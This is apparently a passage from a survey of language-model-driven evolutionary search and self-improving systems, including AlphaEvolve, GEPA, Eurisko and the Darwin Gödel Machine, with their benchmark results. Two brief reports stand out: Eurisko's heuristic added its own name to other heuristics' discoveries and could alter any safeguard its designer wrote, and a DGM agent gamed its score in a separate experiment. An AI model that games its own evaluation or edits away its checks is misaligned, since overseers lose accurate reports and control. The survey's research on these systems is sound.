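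Georgiev and colleagues also compared two language models as sources of mutations, one of which cost 15 to 30 times as much as the other. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. On the Nikodym problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Some searches went better when the cheap model made a few of the suggestions than when the expensive model made all of them, perhaps because even poor suggestions add variety.

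Other AI systems have since solved open problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 with resolving many problems posed by Paul Erdős, and OpenAI's Astra model with ten results on long-standing questions.

### Google's own figures

Outsiders can't check most of Google's figures for AlphaEvolve's practical benefits. For example, Google reports that an evolved heuristic recovers 0.7% of its data centres' computing capacity. The procedure behind this figure is sound. Engineers evolved the heuristic, a function only a few lines long, in a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and then measured the result on the real machines.

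Another heuristic divides up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. Google reports that this operation ran 23% faster on average than with its experts' heuristic, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but Novikov and colleagues say standard design software found the same simplification independently.

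In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added a much longer list of claims, including these:

| Task | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting genetic variants | 30% fewer errors | Google's existing model |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | Success rate up from 14% to over 88% | The same kind of neural network before the changes |
| Simulating molecules on a quantum computer | 10 times less error | Circuits optimised by conventional methods |
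| Writing to Spanner, a Google database | 20% less excess writing | The previous rules |
| Planning routes for FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | The company's previous, heavily optimised routes |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice as fast | The previous training speed |

The announcement doesn't describe the tests or list the projects that failed. It is good evidence that engineers find AlphaEvolve useful on many kinds of problems, but weak evidence of how large the typical gain is.

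### Letting the model run experiments

In AlphaEvolve, the language model writes each candidate without being able to run it. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, tested how much it helps to let the model try out its ideas first. Each island in their system has an agent, a language model that keeps a continuous record of its work and can use tools. The agent may write and run up to ten experiments before it submits a candidate. The comparison version is identical except that its agents can't run these experiments.

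One task was to pack items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The score was the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. The agents never saw the test cases but knew how the researchers had generated them. The table gives the average over five runs, with the cost per run in brackets. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, had twice as many candidates to work with.

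| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% ($1.08) | 5.5% ($0.42) | 5.7% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% ($4.48) | 6.3% ($0.56) | 5.5% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% ($3.69) | 6.0% ($0.34) | 6.1% ($1.10) |

On a standard set of fresh problems, the versions with experiments averaged between 2.9% and 4.1%. FunSearch's published heuristic for this task scored 5.3%. The search started from a simple rule that puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room, and that rule scored 5.8%.

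One agent used experiments to improve the starting rule. It ran the rule on 400 sequences of its own and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps smaller than the smallest item. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste for each amount of room left, and wrote a rule that minimises the expected waste. Its first submission cut the score from 6.6% to 5.4%. The agent looked for the cause of a weakness before changing the rule, much as Turing hoped an experimenter would do with a machine.

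Experiments also helped on a second task, scheduling jobs in a simulated factory, but with a small budget the version without experiments did better because it made cheap improvements early. Across both tasks and all three models, experiments had a statistically significant advantage in five of six comparisons.

A third task was to recover 12 known equations from data. The version with experiments recovered 11, while the one without recovered six at nearly twice the cost. For one equation, the hard part was finding the frequency of a repeating pattern. Two of the three agents with experiments scanned possible frequencies and found the exact equation in their first submission, while the search without experiments took 107 submissions. However, the researchers ran each version only once per equation. The agents also had the data that the evaluator used, so their experiments could partly replace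 the official tests.

### Letting the agent change the search

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, gives an agent more control. During the search, Organon can rewrite its own rules for choosing parents, making mutations and keeping candidates, but it can't change the official evaluator or its budget of 100 candidates.

On ten optimisation tasks from programming contests, Organon averaged 2,479 points. The best of three rival systems averaged 2,056, and the starting programs averaged 1,875. On one task, Organon's program would have won the original contest. Organon did less well in mathematics, finishing behind two rivals at packing 26 circles and last of the four systems at placing points in a triangle.

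It isn't clear how much of the gain came from Organon's changes to itself. On 14 of 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first change, but that change typically came after only four candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway. Some of the changes also added tests that run code, which the rival systems couldn't do, and AgenticEvolve suggests that this alone can help a great deal. The systems had equal numbers of candidates but not necessarily equal amounts of computing. Ahmed and colleagues say that repeated runs and tests with individual changes removed are still to come.

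The agent's changes could also be wrong. On one task, it wrote a survival rule backwards, so the search kept its five weakest candidates. It later noticed the mistake and revived a discarded candidate. The eventual winner descended from that candidate.

### Have these systems outperformed their designers?

The answer is yes in sense (a), finding results that the designers couldn't find. The larger cap set and the 593 spheres are the clearest cases, because anyone can check them and specialists had long worked on these problems.

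The evidence for sense (b), doing a task better than the designers, is good but narrower. The heuristic for training Gemini beat one that experts had written for the same job, and Google says that days of automated search replaced months of engineering. Organon's winning contest program was compared with people rather than existing software, but unlike the contestants, Organon started from a program that another AI system had written.

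None of these systems has been shown to be better than its designers at making improved systems (sense (c)). Gemini stayed the same throughout AlphaEvolve's searches, and a 1% cut in training time makes the next model cheaper to train but not a better designer. Organon changes its own search, but nobody has compared it with an engineer who had the same budget.

People also contributed a great deal. Two outside mathematicians, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve first set records, and advised on how to present them to the system. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. People wrote the evaluators, and a flaw in one could have produced a false record. The language models had learned to program from code written by a vast number of people, so AlphaEvolve relied on human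 expertise even when it outperformed its designers.

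## Can prompts and agent programs be evolved to reason better?

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve programs. The same kind of search can improve how a language model works on a problem, by evolving its prompts or the scaffold around it. The model's weights stay the same, so any gain must come from using them better.

### Promptbreeder and ADAS

Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolves prompts for a type of task, such as school arithmetic problems. Each candidate combines task prompts with a mutation prompt, the instruction a language model follows to rewrite them. The search picks two candidates at random, scores both on a sample of questions and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. Sometimes the model rewrites the mutation prompt too. Mutation prompts aren't scored directly, but those that produce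 good task prompts tend to spread because they are copied along with them.

Changing a prompt can change what a model does in one call, but it can't add more calls. Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS (Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, 2024), evolves whole scaffolds. A language model reads an archive of earlier scaffolds with their scores, proposes a new design, writes it in Python and checks the draft. The search then tests the scaffold and adds it to the archive. Code can express any sequence of calls, so the search space includes votes, debates and repeated checks.

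But code can also crash. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) re-tested ADAS and found that a newer model wrote worse scaffolds than an older one, partly because its scaffolds often failed while trying to draw plots.

It isn't clear whether candidates should be written in natural language or code. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) trained one model to mutate trading rules written in English and another to mutate the same kind of rules written in code. The searches in English improved faster, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and trading rules are much simpler than most reasoning procedures.

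### Learning from written feedback

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt's failures to decide how to revise it, which most of Promptbreeder's mutations do not do. GEPA runs a candidate on a small batch of tasks and records everything the model wrote, the scores, and any comments from the evaluator, such as an error message. A language model reads this record, tries to identify which instructions caused the failures, and rewrites one of the candidate's prompts. If the new version does better than its parent on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set of tasks and adds it to the pool.

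GEPA uses the scores on that larger set to choose which candidates become parents. A candidate qualifies only if it has the top score, or ties for it, on at least one task. GEPA also excludes any candidate if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks at random among the rest, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best.

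| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 2/3 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 1/3 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

A and C share the top score on task 1, A is best on task 2, and B is best on task 3. A dominates C because it does better on task 2 and equally well on the other two. Dropping C leaves A as the best on two tasks and B as the best on one. A search that always built on the candidate with the best average would choose B every time and never develop whatever makes A good at the first two tasks.

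If C had scored 75, 75 and 85, it would have the best average but could never become a parent under this rule, because it wouldn't be best on any task. As *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains, the rule removes nothing from the pool, so GEPA would still return C if the search ended there. The problem is smaller when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because a candidate then shares the top score on every task it gets right.

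Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's selection rule on four kinds of task with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always building on the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping only the best four.

They also compared GEPA with GRPO, which changes the model's weights. The table gives scores for Qwen3 8B in per cent.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
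|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Finding evidence to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Using an outside model without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task, while GRPO used 24,000. Results for GRPO depend heavily on the implementation, as the conflicting comparisons with evolution strategies showed, so the size of GEPA's lead is uncertain. The pattern across tasks is more informative, with GEPA gaining most where the model had to work as part of a larger system and much less in mathematics.

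### What one evolved prompt changed

One of the evolved prompts suggests why. The system that answers questions from several articles searches once, summarises what it finds and then searches again. The original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

The prompt that GEPA evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, is about a page long. It explains that the first search used the original question, and instructs the model to work out what is still missing rather than rephrase the question. In one of its examples, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the model should search for something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

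With the new prompt, the model compares the question with what it has already found and searches for what is missing. This is a better strategy, but the prompt also supplies information that the original left out, namely that the first search used the question word for word, so repeating it would probably find the same articles. An engineer who read enough failures could have written similar instructions. Evolving all the system's prompts raised its share of correct answers from 38% to 69%.

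### Evolving the steps of an agent

In *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) evolved the sequence of steps an agent follows. Their system, EvoOR-Agent, works on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. It reads a problem in ordinary language, turns it into equations, and writes code for a solver, a program that finds the best solution.

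In EvoOR-Agent, each candidate is a chain of steps for analysing the problem, building the mathematical model and writing the code. The system merges all the chains into one network, treating equivalent steps from different candidates as the same point. A new path through the network can therefore combine one candidate's way of setting up equations with another's way of checking code. The search favours connections that good candidates use, but also gives some weight to those it has rarely tried. For mutation, a language model rewrites one phase or the whole procedure, sometimes using a library of methods from research papers and public code.

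The population has ten candidates. Each generation keeps the best two and makes three by recombination and five by mutation. The table shows training problem scores from one search, along with some of the failures that Huang and colleagues report.

| Generation | Best candidate | Source of a new best | A weak candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% | Written with the library | 44.1% |
| 1 | 74.3% | No improvement | |
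| 2 | 77.5% | Recombination | 46.8% |
| 3 | 80.7% | Recombination | 49.9% |
| 4 | 82.2% | Recombination | |
| 5 | 84.8% | Recombination | 64.9% |
| 6 | 86.0% | Recombination | |
| 7 | 86.6% | Not reported | |
| 8 | 87.3% | Recombination | |

Recombination produced at least six of the seven improvements, although mutation made more of the new candidates. Both could also ruin a working procedure. The candidate that scored 46.8% in generation 2 was worse than many of the starting candidates. When the search continued to generation 15, the training score kept rising, but the score on fresh problems slipped from 86.8% to 86.3%. The number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) nearly doubled.

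The best procedure has 35 steps. OR-LLM-Agent, an agent that people designed for the same job, mostly goes straight from the problem to a mathematical model, then to code and a result. The evolved procedure adds three things:

- it defines the sets, known quantities, decision variables, objective and constraints one at a time;
- before writing code, it checks whether the equations are linear and whether an exact solver can handle a problem of that size;
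- if the solver finds no valid solution, it goes back and looks for a mistake in the model.

Suppose an agent has to work out how many lorries to hire. If it writes all the equations at once, it can easily forget that the answer must be a whole number. It is more likely to notice this if it first has to list each variable with its limits. The last addition relies only on the solver's own messages, so the agent can find out that something is wrong without knowing the correct answer.

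With the DeepSeek-v3.2 model, EvoOR-Agent beat OR-LLM-Agent on all seven sets of problems. On the two sets the search never used, it scored 93.3% and 92.6%, compared with 88.2% and 87.4% for OR-LLM-Agent. EvoOR-Agent also used about 29% more tokens per problem, which may explain part of the gain.

The library contains an entry on OR-LLM-Agent, so the search could draw on the design it was compared with. But a version without the library also won on all seven sets, and it averaged 84.1% on the five used in the search. A version that evolved ordinary text instead of paths through the network averaged 75.8% on those five. The way candidates are written made a large difference, as Minsky's argument about representations would suggest.

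### Selection without an exact checker

A solver's answer is easy to check against a known correct answer, but many questions don't have one. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) has the language model itself judge which of two answers is better. It evolves answers to a single problem and leaves the procedure that produces them as its designers wrote it.

It starts with 20 answers and compares each with four others. Some answers happen to meet stronger opponents, so counting wins would be unfair. OpenDeepThink instead estimates a strength $s$ for each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is

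$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

An answer that is one unit stronger than its opponent should win 73% of the time. The best five answers are kept unchanged. The model also rewrites the best 15 using the criticisms from the comparisons, and the worst five are dropped. After three generations, a final round with ten comparisons per answer determines which one to submit.

Asking the model to compare answers is much more reliable than asking it whether each one is correct, because models tend to judge wrong answers to be correct. In a test on 500 pairs of programs, comparison identified the better program 86% of the time, while separate judgements did so 59% of the time.

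On 64 hard programming problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11% with a single attempt. Picking the winner from the first 20 answers raised this to 23%, and three generations of evolution raised it to 50%. Criticism helped more than praise. Of 306 wrong programs, the model repaired 48 with no feedback, 52 when given only their strengths, and 74 when given criticisms from four comparisons.

The method can also make answers worse. On 82 expert-level questions from many fields, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two generations. It rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. That category had only eight questions, so the fall amounts to two answers. Still, one would expect such a fall if the judge can't recognise a good answer.

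### How far can a better procedure raise a fixed model?

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, a majority vote over 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 15%. With an exact checker, even a much weaker model can be useful, since one that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300. Neither voting nor checking helps if the model never produces a correct answer.

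OpenDeepThink's results are consistent with this. On 50% of the hard problems, at least one of its first 20 answers was already correct, and it solved the same share at the end. So evolution did about as well as a perfect checker could have done by picking from the original answers, though not necessarily on the same problems. Two other Gemini models had 17 problems that they never solved at the start, and no more than 5% of the answers to any of these were correct in any generation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method amplifies partial competence without creating new abilities, but they didn't test this directly.

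Recombination might get past this limit. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) splice together parts of different attempts and score them on smaller goals within the problem. They argue that this can produce chains of reasoning the model would almost never write from start to finish. These unusual chains can be wrong, however, so the search needs a good way to judge the parts.

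A better procedure can make up for a weaker model, but a stronger model with a human-designed procedure may still do better. In the EvoOR-Agent experiments, Qwen 3Max was the weakest of the four models in a single attempt. With an evolved procedure, it beat a single attempt by DeepSeek-v3.2 on all seven sets of problems, but it lost on six of them when DeepSeek-v3.2 used the human-designed agent.

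Prompts can lower performance too. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse and found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The search had added trivia about honey and dolphins to the prompt, and the model began to end most replies with a copy of the answer placeholder instead of the answer. A poor starting prompt can therefore hide abilities the model already has, and some gains from evolution may come only from removing that handicap.

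Newer systems may have fewer flaws for evolution to remove. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tried GEPA with GPT-5.4 on banking and coding tasks, starting from two well-developed scaffolds. Success rates changed by −1.8 to +2.7 points, compared with an average gain of 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini on GEPA's original tasks. The tasks differ, so this comparison isn't a clean test of whether better models benefit less.

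### Do the gains carry over?

Evolved prompts and scaffolds often work with models other than the one used in the search. Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from evolving them with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) reports that a scaffold found with a 0.6-billion-weight model raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on earlier mathematics contests from 18.5% to 28.7%. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that coding scaffolds evolved with a Qwen model helped DeepSeek models.

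Such transfer can fail for practical reasons. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes a scaffold that feeds all its notes back to the model at every turn, with no limit on their length. With a new model, the scaffold's strategy seemed to work on the tasks it finished, but it left others unfinished.

Evolved methods transfer less easily to new tasks than to new models. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) found that evolved prompts mostly kept their benefits with other models but remained specific to their task. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tested two other methods that had learned from terminal tasks. On repairs to existing software, both did worse than the scaffold they started from and used 11% to 29% more tokens, because the model still had to read their old lessons on every call.

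Wang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering 16 agents evolved by four methods, including GEPA and the Hyperagents system. Every agent solved some tasks that its starting version had failed in all eight attempts, but also failed some that the starting version had solved at least once. Some of these changes are probably luck, since an unchanged agent can succeed in one set of eight attempts and fail in the next. The agents' success rate rose by an average of 2.0 points on the collections of tasks used for evolution, which included tasks that had guided the search. On other collections of the same general kind, seven agents improved, nine got worse, and the average change was about zero.

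## Can the process that makes the improvements evolve too?

GEPA and AlphaEvolve evolve prompts and programs, but the code that runs the search stays as its designers wrote it. If a search could also change that code, the improved code might make better changes, including further changes to itself. Sense (c) of outperforming the designer, being better at making improved systems, depends on this. Researchers have been trying to build such systems since the early 1980s.

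### Eurisko

In 1976 Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code, changed the code to make new concepts, and used heuristics Lenat had written to decide which were worth pursuing. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM made super-intelligent machines seem close, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

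Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to AM's inability to find new heuristics. Whenever it reached a new area of mathematics, it had only its old heuristics to work with. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics another subject for his next program, Eurisko, to explore. Eurisko stores a heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic can modify another or even itself.

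This proved much harder than Lenat had expected. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, explains that AM had benefited from a close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. A small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful concept, but the same kind of change to a heuristic nearly always made it useless or worse. Lenat therefore designed a notation that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as a quick check of whether it might apply, a slower check of whether it really does, and the actions to take. Changing one part then usually left a heuristic that made sense. According to Lenat and Brown, AM and EURISKO both worked as long as small changes in the notation produced meaningful changes in the ideas, and stalled when they no longer did.

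Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Eurisko gave each kind of weapon a value between 0 and 1,000 and adjusted it based on the results of simulated battles. The value of energy guns fell to 100, for example, because ships could carry enough armour to make them harmless. In 1981 Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, excluding most of the fleet's unusual features, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

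These wins are early examples of a search finding something its designer probably wouldn't have found alone. But Lenat had entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and he reviewed the program's results between runs. He gave himself about 60% of the credit. The wins are also stronger evidence of Eurisko's ability to design ships than of its ability to improve its own heuristics.

Changing heuristics was slow, because Eurisko might have to invent and test a dozen new concepts to find out whether one new heuristic was any good. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept. He also let Eurisko edit the code that decided what it would work on next. This always caused bugs, which he attributed partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming.

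One new heuristic's value soon rose to nearly the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added, so he finally put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which runs a program that searches for mathematical proofs about the machine's code. The machine changes its code only after proving that the change will be beneficial. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the machine may even rewrite the proof search under the same condition.

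Almost no useful change to a modern system comes with such a proof. Giving a coding agent a tool for running tests might help on one project and confuse the agent on another, and nobody can prove in advance how a language model will respond. Later systems therefore make the change first and then test the new version. This is practical, but a test measures only how the new version did on particular tasks, while a proof would cover everything in the machine's mathematical description of its world.

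### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to coding agents, which are language models with scaffolds that let them read, write and run code. An agent's scaffold is itself code, so the agent can edit it.

1. The archive starts with a single agent. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files.
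2. The DGM picks parents from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, its record of a task it failed and the results of the official tests. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
4. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
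5. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two sets of tasks, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the top two gets another 140.
6. Every child that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

If an agent has solved a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

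$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls with every working child, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same agent. An archive of three agents might look like this:

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Chance of becoming the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 24% |
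| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 11% |

The best agent has already had four working children, so the second-best is more likely to be the next parent. Even the worst has a reasonable chance of being chosen.

### How much did the DGM improve?

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

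The SWE-bench tasks had guided the search, so that result isn't a held-out test. The Polyglot figures are better evidence because they cover the full benchmark, most of which the search hadn't used. The best agent scored 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks the search had used, so some of the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks.

The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace exact pieces of text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. A good programmer could have thought of these changes, but the evolved agents compared well with agents people had built. On SWE-bench, the best one did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, though not as well as the best commercial agents. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, a coding agent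 whose developers had been testing it on the benchmark for over a year.

The improvements sometimes worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The Polyglot agent had a much smaller advantage with the same Claude model, scoring 36.8% compared with 35.6% for the original, a difference of about three tasks out of 225. The search had tested the Polyglot agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, so many of their changes may have corrected weaknesses specific to that model.

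OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These faults affect both the original and the evolved agent, so they don't explain the gain, but they make the 50% score a poor measure of how well the agent can program.

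The o1 model also saw the official tests for the tasks it was diagnosing, which could have helped agents memorise solutions. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, although a DGM agent did game its score in a separate experiment.

### Which parts of the DGM mattered?

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (tasks used in the search) |
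|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it a single bad change became the starting point for everything that followed. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, too, some of the candidates that led to a good result looked like failures.

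Letting the improver evolve also helped, but by less. When the original agent made every change, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full version, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The remaining 10 or 11 points are the best evidence that the agents became better at improving agents. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference on Polyglot, where the full DGM averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. However, the full version's SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed improver, so extra computing may explain part of the difference. Other researchers have since re-analysed the DGM's logs to see how much of its gain came from evolution.

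The share of children that could still edit code measures the improver's skill more directly. It was 51.3% for the full DGM and 32.5% when the original agent made every change. Nearly half of the full DGM's children were broken, but a language model that already knows how to program still does far better than Eurisko, which failed every time it edited its control code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

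The DGM uses an agent's own score to predict how good its descendants will be, which can be misleading. Suppose one agent gains a special rule for a common type of error, while another tidies up its code. The rule raises the first agent's score immediately but may not help its descendants improve further. The tidying solves no extra tasks but makes every later change easier. Animal breeders have a similar problem with bulls, which give no milk, so they judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

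Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report such a mismatch between coding agents' scores and their potential for self-improvement. Their system judges each potential parent by its clade, a term that the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose two agents have these results:

| Agent | Tasks it solved | Tasks its descendants solved | Clade total |
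|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 20 of 60 | 32 of 80 |
| B | 9 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 45 of 80 |

The DGM would prefer A if both had the same number of working children, but B's clade has done better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't simply choose the higher total, since a clade with only a few results might have been lucky or unlucky. If a clade has $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the search draws a random success rate from the distribution

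$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+S),\ \kappa(1+F)\big)$$

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. This distribution is narrow when a clade has many results and wide when it has few, so new agents sometimes win the draw. The constant $\kappa$ controls how much the draws vary. With $\kappa$ equal to 1, B beats A about 98% of the time. If the draws used only the agents' own results, A would win about four times in five.

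The Huxley-Gödel Machine also spends its tests differently. The DGM gives each working child a whole batch of tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine hands out tasks one at a time and concentrates on promising agents. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine*, which builds on this system, it creates a new agent only when

$$N^{a} \geq \text{number of agents so far}$$

where $N$ is the number of tests so far and $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 0.6, for example, the search will have made about 63 agents after 1,000 tests.

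*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of every clade could do whatever Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. No real search has access to those values, because they depend on descendants that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate them from the descendants it has already made, and it has the least evidence about the newest agents.

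*Huxley-Gödel Machine* claims "human-level" development of coding agents in its subtitle. This means its best agent matched the best human-engineered agents on a benchmark related to SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the agent with human programmers.

### Giving the improver better evidence

A better way to choose parents is of limited use if the improver can't identify their flaws. In the DGM, the improver works from one failed task at a time. A single failure can have many possible causes, some of them specific to that task.

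The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* sometimes shows the improver two records at once. They can come from the same agent on different tasks, which helps reveal a recurring weakness. They can also come from two agents on the same task. If only one agent solved it, the improver looks for what that agent did differently and adapts it to the other agent's code.

Suppose a task requires ten parts of the scaffold to work, and an agent fails it because one part is faulty. An improver that picks one of the ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the agent fails a second task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only three of these parts, the chance rises to 33%. *Mendel Gödel Machine* proves that such comparisons help whenever they correctly narrow down the cause. That isn't guaranteed, because two failures can have different causes. The paper's simulations don't establish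 that the comparisons help either, because they take the size of the advantage as an input.

The experiments are more encouraging. The system raised a Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. Comparing this with the DGM's rise from 14.2% to 30.7% doesn't show which method is better, because the DGM used older models and started from a lower score.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes other variants. One combines experience from several branches of the archive, and another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves a reviewer together with the coding agents.

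### Hyperagents

The DGM's agents can get better at self-improvement because their task and their method of self-improvement are both programming. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that got better at it wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. The DGM also relies on o1's diagnosis, which uses a prompt that the DGM's designers wrote for coding agents and that the search can't change. Adding another program to improve the diagnosis wouldn't solve this, since something would then have to improve that program.

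Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this in *Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised in November. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and an improver that changes hyperagents. The improver can edit either part, including itself. Its initial prompt gives it almost no guidance, telling it only to modify any part of the code.

They first checked that the change did no harm in programming. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points compared with 16.5 for the original DGM. They then ran the search on two other tasks at once: predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. The reward functions had to make a simulated four-legged robot walk forward during the search, and raise its body as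 high as possible in the held-out test.

The table gives the median held-out score over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis prompt customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the starting improver throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
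| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In the robot results, the strategy itself changed. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always made the robot jump, while the customised DGM's often made it just stand tall.

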